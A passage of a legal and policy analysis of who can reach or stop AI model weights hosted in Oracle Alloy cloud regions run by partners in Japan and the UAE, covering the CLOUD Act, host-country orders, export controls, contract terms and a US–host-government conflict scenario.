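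Prosecutors might avoid the dispute. Department of Justice guidance tells them to seek a business customer's data from the business itself where this is practical and wouldn't harm the investigation. This doesn't work when the business is the suspect, but prosecutors could also ask Japan for help under a treaty. The Japanese authorities would then get the weights under Japanese law and send them to the United States, which can take many months.

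### Objecting that foreign law forbids it

If Japanese law forbade the disclosure, Oracle could raise the conflict in the US court. The Act has a special procedure for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States on electronic evidence and offer providers similar rights to object. The provider has 14 days to file a motion, must preserve the data in the meantime, and usually doesn't have to hand it over until the court decides. The court may cancel or change the order only if it finds that:

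- compliance would break the other country's law;
- the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident;
- the interests of justice favour doing so, given factors such as the penalties the provider faces, the importance of the evidence, and other ways to get it.

Without an agreement, the court applies an older test that weighs the interests of both countries. The Bank of Nova Scotia lost under a test of this kind, so a Japanese law against disclosure would not by itself guarantee that Oracle could refuse. A customer relying on such a law should check whether Japan has an agreement in force and whether the law prohibits disclosure to a foreign court.

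### Orders from the host country

Japanese authorities have a simpler route to the same weights. The telecoms company, its staff, its building and the servers are all in Japan. Japan has joined the Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to have the legal power to order companies in its territory to hand over data they possess or control. Investigators could serve such an order on the telecoms company without anyone having to decide whether US law applied.

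The partner might be unable to comply in full. If only Oracle's engineers can log in to the AI cluster, the partner can preserve the servers but can't easily extract a file from them. The authorities might then turn to Oracle's Japanese subsidiary, which would face much the same question about control as its parent would in an American court. If the start-up held the only key, the partner and Oracle could produce only an encrypted file, at least until the model was running.

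The economic security law behind Fujitsu's compliance guide could affect who may maintain a power company's systems in an Alloy region, but it isn't the obvious way to get a copy of a model.

In the United Arab Emirates, where du runs its Alloy region, the government can also reach the operator, the building and the hardware. A foreign developer should ask a local lawyer who can order du to hand over data, whether a judge must approve the order, whether du may tell the customer, and how du or the customer could appeal. It shouldn't assume that local law has an equivalent of the American probable cause requirement. Du also sells to public bodies, so a ministry could be a customer of the region while another part of the government issues orders to du.

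### What Oracle publishes about government requests

Oracle's published procedure, last found in a 2023 document, requires staff to forward any government request to its lawyers, who decide case by case whether it is valid and binding. Oracle says it challenges requests that are not, promptly notifies the customer and the relevant data protection authorities, and discloses as little as the law allows. If the law forbids notifying the customer, Oracle asks the authority to lift the ban and keeps a record that it asked.

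None of this mentions Alloy. In ordinary Oracle cloud contracts, the customer is the organisation whose data is at stake, but in Alloy, Oracle's customer is the operator. On a literal reading, Oracle would notify the telecoms company, and the bank would learn of the request only if the telecoms company told it. US judges can also forbid a provider to notify anyone, generally for up to a year under Department of Justice policy.

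In the 2024 paper, Oracle argues that an Oracle company that receives a CLOUD Act request "shouldn't have possession, custody, or control" of data in Oracle's EU Sovereign Cloud, because that cloud has local companies and staff and a separate realm. Oracle makes no such claim for Alloy in its discussion of government requests, though Alloy also has a separate realm and its operator is an independent company, which might seem a stronger basis for the claim than a subsidiary. An Alloy partner could reasonably ask Oracle to put such a claim in writing, along with the facts that support it.

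Oracle also reports every six months on the requests it receives. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received 93 (Oracle, 2026): 52 from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 21 from North America, 13 from Asia Pacific and 7 from Latin America. Only two were search warrants, and Oracle provided all or some of the information for one of them. By comparison, Microsoft received 115 US warrants in the second half of 2025 for consumers' content stored outside the United States. Oracle's low numbers suggest that these orders are rare for its customers, but it doesn't break them down by product, so the figures don't show whether any concerned an Alloy region.

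### Export rules on weights and chips

Export controls restrict what may leave a country, so they can affect a developer before it uploads anything. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that controlled the weights of some closed models, and it withdrew the rule that May. The withdrawal didn't give developers general permission to send weights anywhere. Sanctions can still forbid dealings with a particular company or country, and the government can write a new rule. Shortly before uploading a model to a region abroad, a developer should check the current rules with the US Commerce Department, which administers the controls, and in late 2026 it should not rely on an answer from mid-2025.

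Open weights are already public, so the difficult case is a closed model from an American developer that a partner wants to host in the region. Uploading the weights would send them abroad even if the developer kept the key, so the developer should ask whether the encrypted upload counts as an export and whether releasing the key later counts as another.

Sending advanced graphics processors to a partner's data centre may require an export licence. Permission to ship them doesn't necessarily cover their use over the internet by customers in third countries, so the parties need to check the current rules on remote access separately. The partner would have to do much of the checking, because it signs up the end customers and Oracle may not know who they are. Remote access is a much bigger concern for a cloud region in the Gulf that rents processors to start-ups from many countries than for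 one in Japan that sells only to Japanese local governments.

### Suspension, termination and the end of updates

Oracle publishes its standard cloud contracts online, but they are for organisations that buy from Oracle. An Alloy end customer accepts the operator's terms, and the operator has a separate, private agreement with Oracle. The public therefore can't see when Oracle may suspend a whole Alloy region, how much notice it must give, or whether the operator may keep using the software after the agreement ends.

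The public material covers only parts of this. Oracle says in its 2024 paper that its contracts protect customers' rights to their data "even in the event of termination and exit", but doesn't explain how this works when the customer's contract is with a partner. The operator's power to suspend a subscription and the pay-as-you-go arrangement for expired subscriptions apply only to individual customers in a region that is still open.

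If Oracle stopped sending software updates to a region, the servers might keep running for some time, but every flaw that Oracle disclosed and fixed elsewhere would remain unpatched there. It would be sensible for a customer with valuable weights to leave when the updates stop, even if the model still works.

A model developer that licenses a closed model to an operator has no contract with Oracle unless it negotiates one, so the operator has to secure Oracle's promises on its behalf. The developer would need its contract to cover at least these points:

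| Subject | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Which staff of the operator and Oracle may reach the weights, and the developer's right to see their login records |
| Government requests | Prompt notice of any request received by the operator or Oracle, unless the law forbids it, and a duty to challenge invalid ones |
| Export compliance | Who obtains licences, which countries' customers may use the model, and who checks |
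| Loss of support | Immediate notice if Oracle stops updates or support, and a date by which the model must then stop |
| Keys | The developer's right to withhold the key, and the cases in which doing so is not a breach |
| Termination | Deletion of every copy, including backups and crash records, with written confirmation from Oracle too |
| Disputes | Which country's courts decide, and what happens to the model while they do |

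The operator may refuse some of these terms, or Oracle may not support them. Even if the operator accepts them all, a contract can't override a government order. It can entitle the developer to compensation afterwards, but that won't recover a copied model.

### Washington says stop, the host government says continue

Suppose the US government orders Oracle to stop serving a telecoms company in a Gulf state. The host government tells the company to keep its Alloy region running because hospitals and banks depend on it. The region hosts an American developer's closed model and a local bank's fraud model, both on ordinary servers. The CLOUD Act would not resolve the conflict, because it deals with disclosing data and this order is about providing a service.

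Oracle's American parent must obey the US government. The telecoms company answers to its own government, and a US court could bind it only if it had sufficient contacts with the United States. If the US government ordered Oracle to withdraw its services, Oracle's engineers would log out, updates would stop, and Oracle would no longer answer the telecoms company's support tickets.

Much then depends on the wording of the American order. If it only forbids Oracle to provide services, the software already in the region can probably keep running. If it requires Oracle to shut the region down, Oracle may be able to, since software in the core of the platform can restart and wipe servers. The telecoms company might expect this and block Oracle's management traffic at its firewall, if it has one. That would break Oracle's connection rules, but the company could say its government had left it no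 choice.

The region might then run normally until the first fault that only Oracle can repair, such as a failed identity service. The host government can order operations to continue, but the order doesn't provide anyone who can fix the fault.

The Japanese government would have one more option, because Oracle has operations staff living in Japan. It could order Oracle's Japanese subsidiary to keep supporting the region. Those employees would then face conflicting instructions from the Japanese government and the American parent, and the region still couldn't get any fix that needed the developers in the United States.

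The American developer may want its model shut down, or the US government may require it. If the developer holds the key, it can refuse to release it the next time the server restarts. The telecoms company can delay this by not restarting the server, but that leaves security fixes uninstalled. The contract may require the telecoms company to delete the weights, but the host government's order may forbid this, and the developer would probably have to argue its case in the host country's courts. The weights are in a building the developer can't enter, and the telecoms company has a strong reason to seek full control of the machines. The developer's best remaining protection would be a program it wrote to stop the model when permission expires, provided nobody has already copied the weights or altered the program.

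The local bank, by contrast, wants the service to continue, but it can't rely on Oracle or on an order from its own government to keep the platform working. If it kept its original weights file in its offices, it can move the fraud model to other processors as soon as it finds some. Customers of the closed model only sent it prompts, so they have no weights to move and must find another model.
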